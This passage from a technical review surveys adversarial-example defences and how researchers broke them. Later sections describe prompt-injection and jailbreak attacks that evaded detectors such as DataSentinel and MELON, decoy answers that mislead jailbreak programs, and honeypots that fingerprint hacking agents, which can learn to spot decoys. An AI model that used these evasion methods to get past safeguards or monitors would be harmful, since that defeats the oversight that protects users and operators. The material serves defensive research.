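Randomness can also mislead an attacker. Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random choice helps little with the next. The designers dismissed an attack over a much larger set of choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

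A third group of defences put so much computation in front of the classifier that gradients vanished or exploded when calculated back through it. PixelDefend, for instance, used a generative model (one that has learned what typical images look like) to move each input towards a more probable image. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack. Because the changed image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients as if the two were identical, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

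A defence's own test results can reveal such problems. If the gradient is useful, many small steps should work better than one large step, and an attacker who sees the model should do better than one who doesn't. A larger perturbation bound should raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no bound. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in the paper that introduced it. Adversarial images made using a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it no lower than 80%.

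### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares image classifiers under a standard attack called AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and needs no tuning for each model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's results with the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

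| Test | Robust models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. It used *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal features around their average values. The model's 6.4% error rate on unaltered images is about thirteen times that of the best ordinary classifier, partly because of the choice of network design. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and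 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

The newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models dates from 2024, so the record was about two years old when Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026. The gap may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress. Testing with a single attack can still overstate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an ImageNet classifier that classified 48.4% of images correctly under a 100-step gradient attack but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

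Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to produce hundreds of millions more. They fitted a formula to the results of many training runs with networks and datasets of different sizes. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it takes the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

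where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the runs. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E remains. With the help of such formulas, the researchers chose efficient combinations of network size and data for a given computing budget. The best network they trained this way used 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record, and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. To get there, current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations, which is roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. This extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means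 little, and a better training method would change it. It does make it unlikely that larger budgets alone will produce a robust classifier.

Part of the remaining error comes from flaws in the test images. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong, and they were often wrong too. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy was about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class; some clearly showed a different one. With the invalid images removed, the network scored 79.5% and the people about 96.5%, so the network was still about 17 points behind. The three labellers are a small sample and, as members of the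 research team, not very independent, but the results are still evidence against the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer.

Robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on images with a limited change to each pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured by a different definition of distance. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy across all the attacks was lower than random guessing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which shifting hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. This evidence concerns convolutional networks in general,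 not adversarially trained ones specifically. A figure such as 75% therefore applies only to the dataset, definition of distance and bound used in the test.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used another neural network to recognise attacks. Others looked for unusual statistics in the image or inside the classifier, and the rest checked whether the label stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

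The experiments tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker creates adversarial examples for the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but doesn't have its weights or exact training data.

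All the attacks used the same basic method. To make the classifier give a wrong label t, the attacker searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image. The loss ℓ compares the classifier's logits (its raw scores) and falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest score for any other class. The constant c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a lower loss, and a binary search finds a suitable value.

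The first detector came from Grosse and colleagues, who gave a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh class for adversarial examples and retrained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and classified half of the rest correctly. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack on the retrained network itself, aiming for one of the ten digit classes, and succeeded every time. The average distance between the original and the altered image was 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 for a network with no detector.

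Gong and colleagues trained a separate network as the detector, so an attack had to fool two networks together. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function, G, which behaves like a classifier with an extra class. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's score for class i out of N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. Then

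G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class, where n = N

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8 (the figures are invented). If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, the highest of all, so G labels the image adversarial. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class scores 4, so G assigns the image to the ordinary class that scored 8. An image that G assigns to the attacker's chosen class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the usual attack can search for one without modification. G is also mostly linear, which keeps its values within a narrow range. If they varied by several orders of magnitude, no single value of c would work. Gong's detector had caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacks, but the attack on G evaded it every time, with an average distortion of 2.31.

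The table shows how several detectors performed. Distortion is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, given first for an undefended network and then for the defended one.

| Detector | Dataset | Share of zero-knowledge attacks caught | Perfect-knowledge attack | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.26 |
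| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeats the detector | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Random removal of neurons (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% | 98% success | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Feinman's detector was the hardest to beat. It ran the classifier 30 times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced the failure to their own loss function, which used the classifier's probabilities and so varied too widely for any value of c to work. They then searched for images that fooled many fixed versions of the randomised network at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10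 it needed about five times the distortion of an attack on an undefended network, but people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of detectors, including one whose parts seemed to complement each other, and defeated them all with small changes to the images. The combinations were not much harder to beat than their separate parts, partly because an image made to evade one detector often evades others.

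### Defences that their designers had tried to break

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers testing against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of every one below the published figure. The designers of 12 of the defences confirmed the results.

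Roth and colleagues built a detector on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. It added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted. Standard attacks are easy to spot this way because they tend to produce images that either barely cross into the wrong class or have unusually high scores. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by altering the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Roth and colleagues had reported catching 71.4% of attacks, but their detector caught 17% of these new images in one configuration and 10% in another. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Tramèr later converted detectors into hypothetical classifiers to check their claims, and this detector was one of two whose claims looked plausible, so passing that theoretical check is not evidence that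 a detector works.

Some designers' attacks on their own defences failed because they optimised the wrong objective. Yin and colleagues gave each class its own adversarially trained detector. After a classifier assigned an image to a class, that class's detector accepted or rejected it. Tramèr and colleagues found the design simple and well tested, and at first expected it to withstand attack. But the designers' attack tried to raise the highest score from any of the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier had mistaken a frog for a truck, the attack might use up its allowed changes on raising the deer detector's score, which didn't affect whether the image was accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried each wrong class in turn and attacked only that class's detector. With a false positive rate of 5%, this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The robust accuracy of a second version, which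 used the detectors alone as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

Complicated attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. A detector by Hu and colleagues accepted an image only if it passed two tests. Random noise had to leave the label unchanged, which rules out images very close to another class, and a gradient attack had to be able to change the label within a few steps, which rules out images too far from one. Hu and colleagues attacked the detector using a loss function with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it in a straight line towards the original image until it passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector flagged none of the attacks. They also found that Hu and colleagues' code left out a standard part of the gradient step, which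 had weakened both the original attack and the detector.

Other designers repeated the mistake of hiding the gradient. The k-Winners Take All defence hides it deliberately, by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the others to zero. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step of their attack.

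Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators should start with the simplest possible attack and use a loss function that always increases as the attack gets closer to success. They also warned against treating their attacks as a standard test, because for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, a standard test, covered four of the same defences but only partially broke two that their attacks broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. Because of these limits, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack.

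### Easy datasets and false alarms

A detector can also seem effective because of a quirk in its test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples differ statistically from ordinary images, and on MNIST the difference was large. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the image borders. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the outer pixels of an ordinary image are nearly always zero, while standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, the difference disappeared.

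Another of Feinman's detectors measured how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembled those of the training images in its assigned class. On MNIST, it raised the distortion that an attack needed from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples resembled their assigned class more closely than the original images resembled theirs, so the detector could not work. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend against judging a defence on MNIST alone.

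Detection rates mean little without false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, the extra-class and separate-network detectors had to reject 40% of harmless images to catch 70% of zero-knowledge attacks. Li and Li's detector put each image through a series of tests and rejected it if it failed any of them. When Carlini and Wagner trained this detector to recognise their attack, its false positive rate was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

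Even lower false positive rates are a problem when attacks are rare. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simpler attacks, but only 81% of zero-knowledge attacks, with 28% false positives. Suppose that a service uses it and one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of a million images, the detector would flag 810 adversarial ones and about 280,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 350 would be genuine. Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%, to test it against strong attacks built with knowledge of the detector, and to publish their code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released their code, even on request.

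### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence by hand takes a lot of scarce expert attention. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences instead. They searched almost all of the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and found 211 suitable defences with published code. Most of the code no longer ran, and they ended up with 51 working implementations. They added 24 from a self-study course that implements the same kinds of defence in short, tidy programs.

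Each agent received the code for a defence and 1,000 images, and could write and run programs. It succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half the original. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that worked through the steps a human attacker would take: get the model running, make it produce gradients, try a single gradient step, and extend that to a full attack. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, this agent broke 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 course versions. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the course versions but fewer than a fifth of the real ones.

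Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly at the early steps. It got 31 of the 51 real implementations running in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Old and untidy code therefore protected many defences that might have had no real robustness.

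These results are a minimum for what agents can do now, because much more capable models have since appeared. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the higher price, an agent that breaks one defence in five costs less than $20 per success. An attacker who can afford that no longer needs an expert for the easier cases, and someone designing a defence can use the same agent to find weaknesses before publishing it.

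### Attackers who cannot see the model

Most of these experiments were white-box tests, which give the attacker a full copy of the defence. This is a sensible way to test a claim of robustness, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand weaker ones. However, a defence that fails may still stop a weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls it an open question whether defences that fail white-box tests still help against attackers who adapt but cannot see the model, and tests nine defences against black-box attackers of different strengths.

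Carlini and Wagner's experiments with a limited-knowledge attacker give some evidence that lack of access to a network makes it harder to attack. They split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and used the first network to prepare attacks on the second. Against Grosse's detector, 98% of the attacks succeeded, but lack of access more than doubled the average distortion needed, from 2.26 to 5.3. The detector accounted for little of this increase, because the same attack on undefended networks had a distortion of 5.1.

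Commercial systems that keep their models secret are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Using a method about ten years old, they altered images to mislead several public image-recognition models at once, then gave the images to products including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because a real attacker could test several versions of an image and use the best one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent these errors, because its answers are based on a misreading of the image. Images meant to jailbreak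 a model or inject instructions into it transfer less reliably from public models to commercial ones.

White-box tests are also a poor measure of the effort needed to attack a live service. The attack on k-Winners Take All calculated 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million for one image. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence gains nothing by making attacks slower to compute, which is largely true if the attacker has a private copy of the model. But a service that returns only labels supplies no gradients, so an outsider would have to estimate them from many queries, which the owner can count, charge for or refuse.

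One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied was a classifier whose random sampling made it misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could succeed without knowing anything about the model or changing any pixels, by submitting the same picture 10 to 20 times on average. The defence fails completely by the usual measure of robustness, but an owner who compared each query with the previous ones could recognise the attack by the second submission.

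## Experiments with honeypots and hidden signals

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke looked for traces that attacks happened to leave. A defender can instead choose the trace in advance, by planting a weakness that attackers are likely to find and other users have no reason to use. Researchers have built such honeypots into image classifiers, language models and the servers that AI hacking agents attack. Related defences build a secret test into the way a system processes text.

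### Planting a trapdoor in an image classifier

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, called their planted weakness a trapdoor. The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training data so that a model gives a chosen label to any image with a certain pattern. Here the model's owner does the tampering:

1. Choose a label that attackers might want, such as one person's name in a face-recognition system. Make a small, faint pattern, for instance a square of 6 by 6 random pixels blended into the image at a tenth of full strength.
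2. Add the pattern to randomly chosen training images, give them all the protected label, and train the network on these images together with ordinary ones.
3. Run many images with the pattern through the trained network and average the activity of the neurons just before the output. This list of numbers is the trapdoor's signature, S.
4. When a new image x receives the protected label, compare its neuron activity g(x) with the signature, and flag the image if cos(g(x), S) > φ.

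The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers have nearly the same proportions. The owner sets the threshold φ so that, for example, 5% of harmless images exceed it.

Training on the pattern creates a wide dip in the loss for the protected label, and an attacker's gradient search tends to end up there. The resulting image activates roughly the same neurons as the pattern. Shan and colleagues proved that images that do this are very likely to receive the protected label. They did not prove that every attack must end up in this dip, and the network's natural weaknesses remain.

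The experiments tested trapdoors on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs and the faces of 1,283 people, using six standard attacks. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, so all the protection came from recognising the signature rather than from making the networks harder to fool.

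The simulated attacker had a copy of the network but not the detector or the training data. Shan and colleagues then tried several countermeasures, some of which gave the attacker more information:

| Countermeasure | What the attacker knows or has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove little-used neurons and attack the reduced network | That trapdoors exist | Fewer than 4.67% of attacks worked on the real network |
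| Scan the network for planted shortcuts | That trapdoors exist | The scan found none when every label had a trapdoor |
| Query the network, train a substitute and attack that | That trapdoors exist | The substitute inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught over 95% of attacks |
| Erase the trapdoor from a copy and attack the copy | The exact pattern | At most 6.7% of attacks worked on the real network |
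| Attack the original network, from before the trapdoor | The original network | At most 3% of attacks worked on the real network |

Four of these five countermeasures craft the adversarial images on a different network, and most of those four failed because the images did not transfer to the trapdoored network. An attacker with a copy of the trapdoored network can attack it directly.

### Carlini's partial break

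Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, partially broke the defense in two and a half hours after Shan and colleagues provided early access to their code. Carlini looked for images within 8/255 of the original that the model mislabeled and that did not resemble the signature the defense checks for. The first attack combined these two aims in a weighted sum. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

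The second attack worked on one aim at a time. If the image already had a wrong label, the next step reduced its similarity to the signature. Otherwise, the next step pushed the image towards a wrong label. Carlini removed the part of this step that would have changed the similarity, so that pushing towards a wrong label did not undo progress against the detector.

The measure of success was the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini's first attack reduced this to 0.46 and the second to 0.02, and at a false positive rate of 10% the detector caught none of the attacked images. An AUC of 0.02 means the attacked images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones.

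Carlini pointed out that an attacker can get a good estimate of the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting neuron activity. This works because the trapdoor pulls ordinary attacks towards its signature. The estimate therefore becomes more accurate the better the trapdoor works against unsuspecting attackers.

Carlini broke only the basic version. Shan and colleagues described both kinds of attack in their final paper, agreed that they defeated that version, and proposed two changes. The detector would compare only a random 5% of the neurons, reselected often, and each label would have several trapdoors. On handwritten digits, the random selection cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to 40%. With both changes, an attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time. Shan and colleagues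 called these results preliminary. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack, on CIFAR-10 and with the same limit of 8/255, against a version that ignores a random sample of neurons. The trapdoor's designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

### Secret keys and second runs

Defences against prompt injection can also rely on a test that the attacker does not see. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a check on text from outside before the main model uses it. The program invents a random key, seven characters long in the experiments, and asks a separate detection model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If g is the detection model, s the instruction with the key k, and x the text, then

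x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s‖x), and clean otherwise.

An injected instruction strong enough to divert the main model should also divert the detection model and stop it from repeating the key. The designers trained the detection model to be especially sensitive to injections and reported that it missed almost none of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, including Data Sentinel. Without needing to learn the key, they used reinforcement learning to find text that made a system detect spam when its user had asked for the sentiment of a message, or the reverse. The system performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would, and the detector missed every attack. The successful text presented the attacker's task as a way of doing the user's, so it did not look like a competing instruction.

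MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects agents that use tools such as e-mail and calendars from injected instructions. When an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request, and MELON uses this to detect attacks. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward private correspondence. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with the same messages but a neutral request that needs no tools. If both runs try to forward the correspondence, the instruction must have come from the messages.

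The two runs may not reach the injected task at the same time, because the second has no user task to finish first. MELON therefore stores every tool command from the second run and checks each command in the first run against the whole list. It ignores the accompanying text, which can differ even when the commands match. A command that appears only in the second run does not raise an alarm, so an injection that fails to divert the agent does not interrupt the user. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, MELON reduced attack success against GPT-4o to 0.32% when combined with prompt augmentation, a defence that adds text to the user's request. The agent still completed 68.72% of the users' tasks.

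Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% success rate against MELON on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, using an automated search that had no information about the defence. By chance, the search found injections that took effect only in the run with the real request. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the search quickly found instructions designed to have no effect in the second run, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped at most about a fifth of the attacks. However, the search could try many injections and get feedback on which ones worked. An outsider who e-mails a stranger's assistant may get no such feedback, unless they can buy the same assistant and practise on a private copy.

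### Answers that mislead a jailbreaker

Programs that search for jailbreaks work in a loop. One model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful, and the first model tries again if it isn't. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that refusals help such programs because each one reliably signals that the prompt needs more work. Their system, ProAct, gives fake answers that look like successful jailbreaks so that the search stops.

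ProAct intervenes only when the target model, or a filter added to it, has refused a request. A second model then receives a short summary of the request and writes a reply that looks like harmful instructions but contains none, such as a meaningless string of symbols presented as an encoded recipe. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge. If it judges the reply harmless, the second model uses the third model's reasons to write a more convincing one.

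The experiments covered 96 combinations of target model, attack program and set of harmful requests. With ProAct, attack success was below 5% in 48 of them, but 18 of these were already below 5% without it. Results varied widely against X-Teaming, an attack that spreads over several turns of conversation. Its success rate fell from 100% to 9% in one test of GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 97% to 78% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B. ProAct worked best together with a filter on the model's outputs. A filter normally has to catch every dangerous answer, but with ProAct a single detection can end the attack program's search. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 8% to 26% of the time against the filter alone, and 0% to 2% of the time when ProAct was added.

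These attack programs were not designed to account for fake answers. An attacker who knew about them could continue after an apparent success, or try to decode the recipe. GPT-4.1-mini was also both the attacker's judge and the judge ProAct practised on, which favoured the defence. A separate check partly addresses this concern. GPT-5 gave 100 of the fake replies an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request.

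ProAct may also harm honest users. It did not change scores on an instruction-following test, but that test contains few prompts that a model would refuse. If the model mistook a harmless question for a harmful one, the user would receive deliberate nonsense instead of an open refusal.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, tried to keep the attacker talking. Their defence uses four cooperating agents. One gives slow, vague replies, another writes answers that seem useful but are not, a third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the others. The researchers tested it with 100 prepared jailbreak conversations of three to ten turns, on four models from 2023 and 2024. Average attack success was between 6% and 14%, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four other defences. Judge models rated the attacker as misled in 53% to 67% of the attacks.

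HoneyTrap also made attackers use more resources, but it is unclear how much more. On GPT-3.5, they used 39% to 62% more than they did against the other defences. The paper also gives a figure of 19.8 times the resources of "baseline scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with this. The defence reduced throughput from 2.3 replies per second to 1.8. Li and colleagues report success rates of at most 17% for "adaptive" attackers, but their test used single prompts prepared in advance and did not include an attacker who suspected deception and changed tactics.

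Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, built the decoy into the model itself. They wrote useless answers to harmful requests and trained models to avoid both these and truly harmful answers, but to prefer the useless ones if the defence failed. For a useless answer u and a harmful answer h to the same request, the added training loss is

−log σ(β·(s(u) − s(h) − m))

where s is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer, σ is the logistic function, and β and m are constants. The loss falls as the useless answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one.

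Simko and colleagues tested this method against strong attackers, including one that learned from a judge's scores which prompts worked on each defended model. Attack success, averaged over several judges, fell in seven of eight settings and rose from 47.4% to 54.6% in the other. The average drop over all eight was about 12 percentage points. The answers that got through were also less useful. On one model, people's ratings of how far an attacker could act on them fell from 1.95 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4. The method did not consistently help against an attacker who could manipulate the model's internal inputs and train on truly harmful answers.

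### Decoys for AI agents that hack

A hacking agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands. In late 2024, two groups independently planted prompt injections for such agents in honeypot servers. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research used the injections to make agents reveal themselves, while a system called Mantis used them to make agents sabotage their own attacks. Mantis also had an active mode that led the agent to compromise the attacker's computer.

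Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, see two problems with this approach. First, taking over an attacker's computer is a form of hacking back, so most defenders cannot use it. Second, developers are training models to resist injected instructions, and a model that resists a criminal's injection will probably resist a defender's too.

Their own traps work without injection. A fake service offers something valuable, such as passwords for a company's servers, but requests information at each step. It may require the agent to name its model when connecting, and then to write a record of the change it intends to make. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models. The service can also hold a connection open to measure how long the harness waits before it disconnects. It can also give the agent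 a password and check whether the agent later uses a masked version, which would show that the harness hides secrets from the model.

To compare possible questions, Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminating power of a step g as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))]

where A and B are two different combinations of model and harness, g(A) is the distribution of A's responses at that step, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The expectation E averages over pairs of combinations. Visiting a web page reveals little, but making up an identity for a registration form reveals much more.

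Two traps identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. A separate test identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues also told agents running six of the models to give a false name. The stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models. These agents knew to hide their identity but had no instructions to disguise their style.

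Identifying the model does not identify the person using it, but it can raise the attacker's chance of being caught if a company runs the model and can search its accounts for the same activity. If the attacker runs the model privately, there are no such accounts to search.

Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hacking agent called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases, and in 97% when its prompt included a list of specific clues. Other researchers have built agents that skip any machine they flag as a possible decoy.

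### How much a decoy depends on secrecy

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from an 1883 work on military ciphers, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues follow it by assuming that attackers know a defence's design. By this standard, a decoy that works only while attackers are unaware of it is a poor defence, and the results for Rouxii support that view.

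The principle allows a secret key if the defender can replace it easily. Shan and colleagues note that the owner of a network can reset a trapdoor after an attacker discovers it, and can change the selection of neurons with almost no effort. Replacing a secret helps only if the attack depends on it and learning the new one takes a lot of work. The attack on Data Sentinel did not depend on the key, so changing the key with every message would not have stopped it. Carlini's method of estimating a trapdoor's signature would also work on a new trapdoor, and the attacker would only need to run some ordinary attacks again.

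A better argument for decoys is that touching just one may be enough to reveal an intruder, so the attacker has to avoid them all. Suppose that a tenth of the machines on a network are decoys and an agent tries 20 machines at random, skipping any decoy it recognises. If it recognises 19% of decoys, as Rouxii did without clues, it has an 82% chance of touching at least one. If it recognises 97%, the chance is only 6%. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal here too. The defender can announce that decoys exist but has to hide which machines they are. Open-source honeypots share features that make them recognisable, and the defender's decoys must not.

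Triggering a honeypot once exposes an attacker only if it happens on the defender's system. Someone with a copy of a trapdoored network can trigger the trapdoor in private any number of times. It must also be unusual for honest users to trigger the honeypot. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to request passwords from a fake server, but many people occasionally ask a chatbot something it refuses, so a single refusal is weak evidence of an attack.

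Knowing that decoys exist can make an attacker work harder, because any apparent success may be false. False successes can be hard to identify. In experiments by Simko and colleagues, a group of standard judge models rated 93.3% of truly harmful answers as harmful, but also 90.6% of the useless ones. A stronger judge, instructed to look out for decoys, accepted 36.1% of the useless answers and rejected 21.8% of the harmful ones. If half of an attacker's apparent successes were decoys, about a third of the answers this judge accepted would be useless.

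None of these experiments measured how much extra work such doubt causes a human attacker. The amount probably depends on how easily the attacker can test the result. An attacker can quickly test a stolen password by trying it, so a fake one wastes little time, although the attempt may raise an alarm. Checking instructions for making a weapon can take expertise, materials and weeks of work.

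## Experiments on monitoring sequences of queries

A black-box attacker who searches by querying the target may need from a few dozen to several hundred thousand queries to find one adversarial example, and most of these queries are slightly different versions of the same image. Stateful detection uses this pattern to recognise an attack before it succeeds.

### Why attack queries look alike

Many black-box attacks estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. If the service returns a score for each class, the attacker can send n copies of an image x, each with different random noise, and compare the losses. An attack called NES combines them as follows:

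gradient ≈ (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ)·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, σ is the strength of the noise and L is the loss. Patterns that produce a higher loss get more weight, so the sum points roughly in the direction of increasing loss. The copies have to stay close to x because the gradient describes how the loss changes only near x. The attacker then takes a small step and repeats the process from the new image.

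If the service returns only labels, the attacker can start with an image that already has the desired wrong label and move it gradually towards the image they want to disguise, checking that the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack does this with small random moves along the border between two classes. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured several such attacks on ImageNet and found that consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs.

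### Counting the accounts an attacker uses up

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence against adversarial examples that uses the history of queries. For each new query, their system does the following:

1. Convert the image into a list of 256 numbers with a neural network called a similarity encoder.
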